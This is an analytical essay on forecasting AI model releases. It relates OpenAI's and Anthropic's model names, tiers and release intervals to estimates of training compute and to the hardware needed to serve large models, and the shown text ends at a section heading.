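In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported, citing OpenAI employees, that Orion's improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than GPT-4's over GPT-3. The model was not reliably better at coding, according to the summary in Digital Trends' *Is AI already plateauing?* A few days later The Information wrote that OpenAI might brand models such as Orion as part of its "o" family of reasoning models. The name still seemed undecided about three months before the release.

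PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* summarises the Wall Street Journal's report of 20 December, which treated GPT-5 and Orion as the same project, then more than 18 months old. On 12 February 2025, however, Altman announced that OpenAI would next ship GPT-4.5, "the model we called Orion internally" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The most direct evidence for a change of name comes from two former OpenAI employees, who told Kahn that the company had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5. Orion never showed the across-the-board leap expected of a model with that name. Nusca (2025), in *What caused OpenAI’s $19.6 billion pivot*, reported the same claim a day before the launch, but from the same two people, so it adds no independent support. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* repeats a similar account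 from a later report in The Information.

Under the hundredfold rule, though, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would be called GPT-4.5. OpenAI also didn't have enough chips for a hundredfold successor when the run began. Nobody has produced evidence that the company planned a bigger run and cut it short, as some outsiders suspect. If the former employees are right, OpenAI was probably ready to call the model from a tenfold run GPT-5, provided it was good enough.

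That is easy to believe, given what it did six months later. It also fits The Decoder's summary that as late as June 2025, two months before the release, nobody at OpenAI thought any model in development was strong enough to be called GPT-5. There were rumours that o1 and o3 had also been candidates for the name. The best interpretation is that OpenAI used the hundredfold rule as a loose guide to compute but kept the whole number for a model that would impress people, so a forecaster who knew everything about the cluster might still not have known the name.

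### How much compute GPT-5 took

Altman had planned GPT-5 as a combined system that would make a separate release of o3 unnecessary, but o3 came out on its own in April. GPT-5 followed in August. Wildeford's *GPT-5* describes the system as essentially two models glued together, a quick one and a reasoning one, with a router that chooses between them for each request.

OpenAI did not disclose the training compute this time either. Epoch AI gives a median estimate of about 5e25 FLOP and thinks the total was probably under 1e26.

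| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple under the hundredfold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2e26–5.7e26 | 6–27 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | About 5e25, probably under 1e26 | About 2.4, probably under 5 | 100 |

A rough calculation from Epoch's figures for OpenAI's earlier models gives almost the same answer. Epoch AI allowed 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP for GPT-4o, and the method based on test scores gives 3.8e25. For the reasoning training behind o1 and o3, its upper allowance was 30% of the base model's compute. If GPT-5 had a base like GPT-4o and the full 30% on top:

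3.8e25 × 1.3 ≈ 4.9e25 FLOP

To reach 1e26, GPT-5 would have needed the largest of these bases, 5e25, and the same amount of compute again in post-training. Even that total is slightly below the low estimate for GPT-4.5. The ranking of the two models by compute is therefore more certain than either estimate, and Epoch AI also considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more.

The calculation depends on GPT-5 having a fairly small base model, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Wildeford inferred this from how fast GPT-5 answers, and guessed that the base model was GPT-4o or its successor, GPT-4.1. Speed alone is weak evidence, because OpenAI was starting to get Nvidia's GB200 racks, which have enough memory to run a very large model quickly. GPT-5's price also suggests a small base model. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a sixtieth and a fifteenth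 of GPT-4.5's prices, though newer chips could explain some of that drop.

The timing is a better argument. Reasoning training has the model generate enormous amounts of text, which is slow for a very large model on older servers. The new racks seem to have reached customers in quantity only around April 2025, and METR had GPT-5 for testing by 10 July. OpenAI would therefore have had two or three months to give a model of GPT-4.5's size its full reasoning training on unfamiliar hardware, which is possible but unlikely.

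None of these figures covers the work that came before the final run. Based on press reports, Epoch found that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was heading from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. A forecaster who saw OpenAI's computing fleet growing in early 2025 and expected the next model to take more compute was probably right about the total, but the hundredfold rule counts only the final run, which was smaller.

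### Why OpenAI trained a smaller model

Epoch AI explains that before September 2024, most language models got about a hundred times as much pretraining as post-training. Reasoning methods then made post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates that developers using them could cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance.

In Epoch's illustrative example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training would make up for a much weaker base, so $20 million of pretraining would be enough, and the total would fall from $202 million to $22 million. The true figures were probably higher, since Epoch elsewhere expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than the $500 million or so that xAI spent on Grok 4. The tenfold saving is also a rough estimate, based on limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

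So far this only gives OpenAI a cheap model as good as GPT-4.5. To get a better one it had to spend more, and Epoch thinks that tripling the compute for post-training was at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. On the cheaper model in the example, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million and tripling pretraining an extra $40 million, so post-training was the obvious choice. But the saving shrinks quickly. After two triplings, post-training costs $18 million, nearly as much as the pretraining, and a third adds $36 million. Epoch cites an estimate that developers were scaling up this kind of training tenfold every four months. It therefore expected the trend to last not much more than a year, which is one reason it expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

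Epoch argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, which it had already paid for, because reasoning training was not ready for a model of that size. Developers have to test which tasks and settings work, and each test on a larger model takes longer and occupies more chips. They also need good training problems, which take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch concludes that OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model in the time it had.

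Epoch's explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's, and it may give too little weight to the cost of serving the model. Epoch mentions that cost in a footnote but sets it aside because OpenAI could have trained a big model and then distilled it (trained a small model to imitate it). Yet ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, and Wildeford estimated that about 98% of them paid nothing. In February, OpenAI had not had enough chips to give GPT-4.5 to its $20-a-month subscribers on the first day. Any model it offered to everyone in August had to be small, and distillation would have added another step to an already tight schedule.

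### Two verdicts on GPT-5

GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4. Epoch AI compared that advance with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The most useful measure in the comparison is METR's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a range from about one hour to four and a half. The two ratios then imply horizons of five and a half minutes for GPT-4 and nine seconds for GPT-3. GPT-4 came out 1,020 days after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4, so the horizon doubled every 197 days over the first interval and every 189 days over the second. By this measure progress did not slow, even though GPT-4 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, and GPT-5 took only two or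 three times as much as GPT-4.

The rest of Epoch's comparison is weaker. Almost every test on which GPT-3 scored above chance had become too easy by 2025. One of OpenAI's small models got 99% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that had once been hard. Epoch therefore had to use different tests for the two steps. It picked tests that people cited widely at the time and that the earlier model struggled with, and such tests are likely to show a large gain however fast models are really improving. For three of the tests, however, Epoch had no scores for the original GPT-4 and used later, improved versions, which makes GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was.

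Reviewers called GPT-5 incremental. Wildeford reviewed the independent results and found it worse than Claude Opus 4.1 at fixing software bugs, level with Google's and xAI's models on graduate-level science, and behind Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles. It was slightly ahead on a test of research skills, but by less than the margin of error. Among the experienced testers Wildeford trusts, a mathematician noticed no improvement in mathematics, and an election forecaster did not think it was good at forecasting elections.

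The two verdicts are compatible because Epoch compared GPT-5 with a model from March 2023, while most reviewers compared it with the models they had just been using. OpenAI's o3 was less than four months old. If the time horizon doubles every 189 days, a model exactly on trend should have a time horizon about 1.5 times that of a four-month-old one. That is a respectable gain, but people who remembered the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 wanted more from a new whole-number version. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and each made GPT-5 less surprising.

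Wildeford made the same point by comparing GPT-5 with a forecast. Before the release, a simple extrapolation had given a time horizon of 2 hours and 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR's result fell well inside that range. Wildeford thought the model disappointed only people with unrealistic expectations, and that the name GPT-5 would have suited o1 better because o1 had introduced a new way of using AI. The capability trend predicted GPT-5 well, although the compute trend was wrong by a factor of about forty.

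### The dispute over pretraining

Many people took the two releases as proof that larger pretraining runs no longer produced much better models. Some had said so before either came out. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus cited as evidence that OpenAI still hadn't built GPT-5 after about two years, despite having billions of dollars and every commercial reason to do so. Nusca's newsletter described the strategy of ever larger pretraining as having "reached the top of the curve". In the summer of 2025, The Information reported on the making of GPT-5 and took OpenAI's troubles as a sign of slowing progress across the industry.

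The sceptics had technical reasons for doubt as well as disappointing results. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, changes to pretraining that had worked on small models failed on larger ones, and OpenAI was running short of good text from the web. OpenAI's staff partly confirmed the data shortage in their video, where one of them said the work had become "much more data bound" starting with GPT-4.5. By the usual rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in compute calls for about three times as much data, but the supply of web text is limited.

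The accounts differ on the first problem. The same video describes the test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, as falling predictably with scale. Both accounts could be true, because a model can improve at predicting text as much as expected without improving equally at the things customers pay for.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's head of research until the previous autumn, gave the best reply in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. McGrew said that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of its training compute, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute again. If that is right, a tenfold run should deliver half the improvement of a hundredfold one, and GPT-4.5 was bound to look modest beside GPT-4. A much larger run also has to wait for a new data centre, while improvements in reasoning were arriving about every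 six months.

The number of chips supports McGrew's account. Josh You estimated for Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 1e27 FLOP, only about fifty times GPT-4's compute, would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use about half of its chips for three months while it also needed them for customers and experiments, which Josh You thought would have been "pretty irresponsible". Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that people were declaring pretraining dead before anyone had finished the data centres that could provide a hundred times GPT-4's compute.

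A hundredfold increase every two years would also require compute to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic. At the recent rate of fivefold a year, a model with a hundredfold increase was not due until early 2026.

Grok 4 is a harder case for the defenders. xAI had the chips, and Transformer reports that the company pretrained the model on more data than anyone had used before. The result was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried to "brute force" progress without its rivals' better training methods. He may be right, but the defence is hard to test if its supporters can blame the methods whenever a large run disappoints.

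GPT-5 is weak evidence about whether scaling works, since OpenAI did not scale up its pretraining. GPT-4.5 is the better test, and it improved on GPT-4o across the board, scoring 18 percentage points higher on graduate-level science and 24 higher on factual questions. (GPT-4o was itself more advanced than the original GPT-4, so the gain over GPT-4 was probably larger.) Scaling up pretraining seems to have still worked, but it had become poor value by 2025, when spending much less on reasoning achieved more. This distinction matters a lot for forecasting, because if pretraining had stopped working, new data centres would be of little use for predicting future models. If it was only too expensive compared with the alternative, larger runs would return once the cheap gains from post-training ran out and the new sites were ready. You did not expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027.

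### When a large model teaches a smaller one

All these comparisons assume that we know which compute belongs to which model. That assumption fails in a case Epoch raises, where a company uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one. The smaller model then benefits from a training run that isn't counted in its own total.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it used GPT-4.5 in this way to help train GPT-5. If it did, counting only GPT-5's final run would still give a total of about 5e25 FLOP. Adding all of GPT-4.5's training compute, 2.6e26 FLOP, would raise the total to about 3.1e26, six times as much, and the model with the higher version number would again be the larger one.

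There is a middle way, which is to count only the compute that the teacher spends on writing the data. A model needs about two FLOP for each active parameter to produce one token. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and many models use only some of them at a time.) Outside guesses that Kahn collected put GPT-4.5 at 4 to 5 trillion parameters. Even if all 5 trillion were active, writing a trillion tokens would take:

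2 × 5e12 × 1e12 = 1e25 FLOP

That would add a fifth to GPT-5's total, and less if only some of the parameters were active.

Ignoring the teacher makes the small model look more efficient than it is. Including all of the teacher's training counts the same compute several times if the teacher helps train several models, which would be the sensible way to use one. Developers rarely disclose enough for outsiders to apply the middle method. Amodei has said that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the involvement of any larger or more expensive model, but few companies give such assurances. Smaller models can also supply some of a larger model's training data, as OpenAI wrote that they did for GPT-4.5.

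A company could fill a new cluster with a very large training run and never sell the resulting model. It could keep that model as a teacher and release only a smaller, cheaper one trained on its output. Someone watching data centres might then forecast the training run correctly, but the only public sign of it would be a small model that was better than its compute could explain.

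## GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 and what release intervals predict

In the eleven months after GPT-5, OpenAI released six more numbered models, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. With that many dates, it's possible to forecast the next release from the usual time between releases, without considering chips or data centres.

| Model | Public release | Days since previous | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
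| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 | $1.25 / $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 | $1.75 / $14 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | None at launch |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | $2.50 / $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | $5 / $30 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 | $5 / $30 (top version) |

The dates are from OpenAI's announcements, though a release rarely happens all at once. GPT-5.1 reached users over several days, as OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) explains. GPT-5.3-Codex was at first available only to paying users of Codex, the company's coding tool, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). GPT-5.6 had a limited preview from 26 June.

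### The median interval

From shortest to longest, the intervals are 28, 29, 49, 56, 77 and 97 days, with a median of 52.5 days. Someone forecasting on 9 July 2026, the day GPT-5.6 came out, would add the median to that date and expect the next model around 31 August. A prediction-market contract on a release by that day should then cost about 50 cents.

The shortest and longest intervals give a range of 6 August to 14 October for the next release. If the next interval comes from the same process as the other six, this range has only a 5 in 7 chance (71%) of being right. The next interval is equally likely to take any of the seven places when all seven are ranked by length, and it falls outside the range if it is the new shortest or longest. Dropping the two extremes narrows the range to 7 August to 24 September and lowers the chance to 3 in 7.

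The rule can also be tested on the releases it would have had to predict, using only the intervals known at the time:

| Release to predict | Median of earlier intervals | Actual interval | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 29 | 68 days too late |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63 | 56 | 7 days too late |
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 28 | 28 days too late |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.5 | 49 | 6.5 days too early |
| GPT-5.6 | 49 | 77 | 28 days too early |

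The average error is about 17 days, excluding the first forecast, which relied on a single interval. Most forecasts of GPT-5 missed by months. But small errors are easy to achieve when releases are only weeks apart. The GPT-5.4 forecast missed by 28 days, which was as long as the interval itself.

Deciding which releases to count is a bigger problem. OpenAI released a smaller, very fast version of its coding model a week after the original, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026). It also released GPT-5.3 Instant, a quick chat model, two days before GPT-5.4, and later presented the two together in *Introducing GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Pro* (2026). Counting both the fast coding model and GPT-5.3 Instant cuts the median to 39 days and moves the forecast to 17 August.

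It is equally reasonable to exclude GPT-5.3-Codex because, as The Decoder points out, GPT-5.3 had a coding model but no main reasoning model. Without it, the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 becomes 84 days, the median rises to 77, and the forecast moves to 24 September. All three counts are defensible, but their forecasts differ by more than five weeks, so it makes sense to use the definition in the contract or question being forecast.

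OpenAI was releasing models faster than in the years before GPT-5, but these six numbers show no speedup within the series. When GPT-5.5 came out, Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, called the turnaround since GPT-5.4 extremely fast and put it at six weeks. It was seven weeks, which is close to the median, and the next gap was longer.

### A new base model called GPT-5.5

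Some new releases add post-training to an existing base model, but GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, had a new base. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz a few weeks or less before the launch that Spud was "a new base, as a new pretrain" and that "maybe two years worth of research" was coming to fruition in it. The version number still rose by only 0.1, as it had for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI presented as a warmer and more conversational upgrade of GPT-5.

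The 49-day interval wasn't unusual either. In the known cases, pretraining and the pre-release period together take at least five months. If that held for Spud, OpenAI started pretraining it by late November 2025, before GPT-5.2 was out, and released three other models while working on it. The two years Brockman mentioned refer to research, not the length of the run, but even a five-month project doesn't show up in the release intervals if another team ships updates during it.

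The releases in between look more like further post-training. GPT-5.3-Codex combined the coding skills of an earlier Codex model with GPT-5.2's general reasoning, and GPT-5.4 brought those coding skills into the main model. OpenAI said it chose the name GPT-5.4 "to reflect that jump" and to make it easier to pick a model in Codex. Fortune (2026) also described GPT-5.4 as combining abilities that had been spread across separate models.

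GPT-5.5 had a new base, and GPT-5.2 may have had a new or improved one too. Kantrowitz asked how OpenAI's models had become so much better at long coding tasks in December 2025, the month of GPT-5.2, and Brockman answered that "a lot of it is about the better base models". That would make two releases out of six with new bases. On this record, the chance that the next release has a new base is somewhere between one in six and one in three, which is too imprecise to be much use as a forecast.

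The record is even less useful for predicting a whole-number name, because none of the six releases had one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives 1 in 8 after six such releases, but most of that comes from the rule's starting assumption. The next model was GPT-6 Astra, which reached its first customers in early September. The intervals were roughly right about the timing but were no help in predicting the name.

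Benchmark scores don't identify the new base either. SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on fixing real problems in software projects, is one of the few benchmarks for which OpenAI reported scores at every step. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, less than a percentage point above GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 had gained almost five points over GPT-5.1 in 29 days, and GPT-5.6 would gain about five over GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, triple its predecessor's 17.6%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, GPT-5.5 gained 7.6 points, about half the 15 points GPT-5.3-Codex had gained over GPT-5.2.

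Brockman argued that a new base model might not look impressive at first because its first release is only an early version of what will follow. Better pretraining, he said, makes every later step easier, because the model learns faster and makes fewer mistakes while it practises. On this account, some of the benefit of Spud's pretraining arrived with GPT-5.6. The software engineer Osmani, in *Notes on GPT-5.6 "Sol"*, judged that GPT-5.6 was not a bigger base model and owed its gains to post-training. This is an outside opinion from the first week of use, but it fits Brockman's account.

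Price is probably the best public clue. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, the steepest rise in the series, and GPT-5.6 kept the same price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) also said that larger models are often slower to serve but that this one matched GPT-5.4's speed, which suggests a larger model. The hardware is less helpful. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, but it had already said the same about the GB200 for GPT-5.3-Codex. All of these clues came on the day of the release, too late to help predict it.

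### Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI changed how it names models with GPT-5.6. The number identifies the generation, and a second name identifies one of three "durable capability tiers that can advance on their own cadence" (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Sol is the flagship, Terra costs half as much per token as Sol, and Luna costs a fifth as much as Sol.

OpenAI changed how it used the word "generation". In November 2025 it said that GPT-5.1 was an improvement "within the GPT-5 generation" and that later upgrades would follow the same pattern. Seven months later it treated 5.6 as a generation of its own, calling Sol "a next-generation model" in the announcement. If Osmani is right about the base, a forecaster who took this phrase to mean a new pretraining run would have been wrong.

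Buyers can infer something about price and capability from the tier names. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Terra scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, and GPT-5.5 scored 54.8. The middle tier thus matched the previous flagship at half the price. If that happens again, a forecaster can roughly estimate the next Terra's capability from the current Sol's. But forecasters can't tell from the names how much compute went into each model, because OpenAI could train Terra separately or distil it from Sol and use the same name either way.

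Model tiers make release intervals harder to interpret. OpenAI released all three tiers of GPT-5.6 together, but it staggered GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 Terra arrived on 26 October, when GPT-6.1 Sol was already in use (OpenAI release notes, 2026). The mean interval in the GPT-5 series was 56 days. If each of three tiers gets a new version that often, at different times, a new model would appear every 19 days on average, without any tier improving faster. It makes more sense to follow one tier, usually Sol, and to check whether a contract on "the next GPT model" would pay out for a new Luna.

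Osmani also theorized that the model was named GPT-5.6 and not GPT-6 to set expectations honestly, because calling it 6.0 when it still behaved like the previous generation "would only burn trust". This is plausible given how people had received GPT-5. Competition was another reason for caution, since a GPT-6 launched that day would have started slightly behind a rival. Sol scored 58.9 on the same index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9.

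The same thinking could explain why Spud became GPT-5.5 despite its new base. It explains some small increments less well. In the GPT-5.2 announcement, an early tester, the chief executive of the coding company Windsurf, said that "the version bump undersells the jump in intelligence". OpenAI chose that quotation to promote the model, but the ARC-AGI-2 score supports it. OpenAI has not said that it considered the name GPT-6 for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. Even if OpenAI was managing expectations, a forecaster could use that motive only by predicting how impressive OpenAI would find its own model.

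### How long the government preview delayed GPT-5.6

eWeek's *GPT-5.6 Rumors* gave 25 June as the rumoured release date. On 24 June Altman told staff that the Trump administration had asked for a staggered release, and hoped that a wider one would follow "a couple of weeks later". The request grew out of talks with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, according to a Reuters report cited by Riley (2026), in *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO*. OpenAI opened the preview to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June and released the models to the public on 9 July.

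The simplest estimate of the delay is 13 days, the length of the preview. Measured from the rumoured date, the delay would be 14 days. The true delay could be shorter, because OpenAI kept testing its safeguards during the preview and might have wanted some of that time anyway. It could also be longer if the talks had already held up the preview.

The computing for safety tests probably took little time. OpenAI spent about 700,000 A100-equivalent chip-hours on automated attempts to break the model's safeguards. The cluster of up to 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 could have done that in about 29 hours, and OpenAI's fleet in 2026 was far larger. Human testing and negotiations with officials are harder to speed up with more chips.

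Without the 13 days, the interval from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 would have been 64 days instead of 77. The government's request therefore accounts for a little under half of the median rule's 28-day error. The new median is 52.5 days with or without those 13 days.

The next forecast shouldn't automatically add another 13 days, because equal waits for the government move every release date by the same amount and leave the intervals unchanged. The interval changes only if the wait gets longer or shorter. Suppose OpenAI would otherwise have been ready to release its next model 52 days after it was ready to release GPT-5.6. The public would get the new model 52 days after GPT-5.6 if the wait were again 13 days, 39 days after if there were no wait, and 69 days after if the wait were 30 days.

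## Claude's names and the chips needed to serve large models

Anthropic had been selling its models in named tiers for more than two years when OpenAI introduced Sol, Terra and Luna. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 in three sizes, named after kinds of writing. Haiku was small, fast and cheap, Sonnet was in the middle, and Opus was the largest and most intelligent. The number stood for the generation and the word for the size, but this scheme worked as intended for only one generation. It should have made Claude models easier to forecast than GPT models, because Anthropic could show that a model was larger by changing the word and keeping the number.

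### How the scheme broke down

Claude's tier names, such as Sonnet and Opus, rank models only within one generation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 20 June 2024, 108 days after Claude 3 Opus, according to the dates in systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*. It was smarter than Claude 3 Opus but had roughly the same price and speed as Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic had planned this. In a November 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that each generation should offer more intelligence for the same cost. He thought that even the new small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was about as good as Claude 3 Opus.

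On 22 October Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. Many users called it 3.6, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic should have found a better name. The shared name still complicates forecasting, because the estimate of two to five months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pre-release period assumes that Amodei was writing about the June model. If he meant the October one, the estimate becomes six to nine months.

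The next version, released in February 2025, was called Claude 3.7 Sonnet, presumably because users were already calling the previous one 3.6. Three months earlier, Amodei had used 3.7 as an example of how software companies can name their products but AI companies can't.

Amodei explained that when pretraining was most of the work, a company could train a small, a medium and a large model together and release them as a family. But large models take longer to train, so the models in a family finish at different times. Meanwhile, researchers find better ways to pretrain a model of the same size, which produces a much better model that still belongs in the old tier. Whatever scheme a company thinks of, Amodei said, "reality tends to frustrate that scheme". Asked what had made the new Sonnet better at programming, he credited both pretraining and post-training. Even a release with an unchanged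 name may therefore have included new pretraining.

Claude 3.5 Opus, one of the models in the scheme, never arrived. Amodei said in the same interview that Anthropic still planned to release it, but gave no date. That week Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had removed the model from its website. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, a spokesperson called the removal a marketing decision to show only available models. According to IBM, Sonnet models remained Anthropic's best until Claude 4 Opus came out, almost a year after the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

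It is unclear whether Anthropic ever trained a Claude 3.5 Opus. If it did, the model did not help to train the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since Amodei has said that no larger model was involved. A likely reason Anthropic dropped Claude 3.5 Opus is that Sonnet was already better than Claude 3 Opus, so a slower and more expensive model would have had to be much better still to find buyers. GPT-4.5 had that problem a few months later. A forecaster who relied on Amodei's stated plan would have been wrong.

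### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic added a tier above Opus with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners, including Apple and Nvidia, so that they could protect their software against AI cyberattacks. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* describes this programme, Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

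Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable, safeguards send questions on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos runs without some of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current versions.

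The new tier soon got out of step with the others. Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, gives the order of the releases:

| Release in 2026 | Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 |
| July | Opus 5 | $5 / $25 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | $10 / $50 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 |
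| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 |

Opus nearly caught up with Fable twice. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 70% on CursorBench, a coding test, at $8.23 per task, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. Later, three weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, Opus 5.5 matched it on most work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and cost 60% less per token.

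Fable 5.2 took the lead again in November and is now stronger than Opus 5.5, despite its lower version number. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives it 65 on the Intelligence Index, the highest score of any model there. Opus 5.5 had led with 58 in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index. Scores from before that change, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 58.9, aren't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for long, complex or difficult tasks.

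Version numbers are comparable only within a tier. Anthropic started a 5.5 generation with Opus, while Fable continued from 5.1 to 5.2. *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026) lists four models that are now generally available (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2), plus Mythos 5.2 for approved users. These five names cover at most four underlying models, and the most capable one has the lowest version number.

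Price gives a better ranking. Fable costs twice as much per token as Opus, which costs twice as much as Sonnet. Following one line of models at a time also makes sense, as it does with OpenAI's tiers. Releases in the Fable line have come 84 and 69 days apart, while a forecaster who counted every Claude release would have expected a new model within weeks.

### Why a company can train a model before it can serve it cheaply

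Anthropic could offer such a large model partly because of the chips it uses. Nesov, who forecast GPT-5 from the chips planned for Abilene, argues that the hardware for serving a model limits its size at least as much as the hardware for training it.

To write each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from their fast memory. Chips joined by very fast links can work as one group, each reading its own share of the parameters at the same time. If the model is too big for one group, the company has to spread it over several. Each request then passes from group to group, and the user waits for all of them in turn. Speed matters less in pretraining, which processes huge amounts of text at once while nobody waits for an answer. A company can therefore pretrain a very large model on chips that would serve it slowly and at great expense.

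Suppose a model has 5 trillion parameters, the highest outside guess for GPT-4.5. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up 5 terabytes (TB). The chips must also store a record of every conversation they are handling. If those records take up as much room as the parameters, the total is 10 TB.

| System | Fast memory per group | Groups needed for 10 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server (8 chips) | 0.64 TB | 16 |
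| Nvidia B200 server (8 chips) | 1.4 TB | 8 |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 TB | 2 |
| Google Trillium | 8 TB | 2 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 14 TB | 1 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 20 TB | 1 |
| Google Ironwood (256 chips) | 50 TB | 1 |

Nesov's method also gives a rough speed limit. Let T be the time a chip needs to read all its memory, and N the number of groups. Half of the memory holds parameters, so reading those takes T/2 in each group, or N × T/2 in all. A request also waits for the stored conversations, but only a fraction 1/N of them is active in each group at a time, which adds T/2 altogether:

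time per pass = T × (N + 1) / 2

An H100 needs about 20 milliseconds to read its memory, so a pass through 16 servers takes 170 milliseconds. A pass through a single GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds, the time its chips need to read their memory. With a shortcut that produces about three tokens per pass, a user would get at most 18 tokens a second from the H100s and 125 from the rack. Actual speeds would be lower, because these figures count only the time spent reading memory.

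Engineers can partly work around the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek served its V3 model on units of 320 chips in 40 servers, although two servers could have held its 671 billion parameters. It spread parts of the model over many machines that work at the same time, so requests don't have to go through all of them in turn. Nesov doubts that this would keep the very largest models both fast and cheap, but DeepSeek's success is a good reason to treat the table as a guide to cost, not a list of what is possible. OpenAI also served GPT-4.5 before it had many of the new racks, though only at a very high price and, at first, to few users.

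A company with millions of users needs large amounts of hardware such as Nvidia's GB200 racks before it can make a very large model its standard one. Nvidia was shipping these racks in bulk in early 2025, but sites with a gigawatt of them were only due in 2026. Nesov used this delay to forecast when OpenAI would get a larger flagship model.

### Testing the argument on Anthropic

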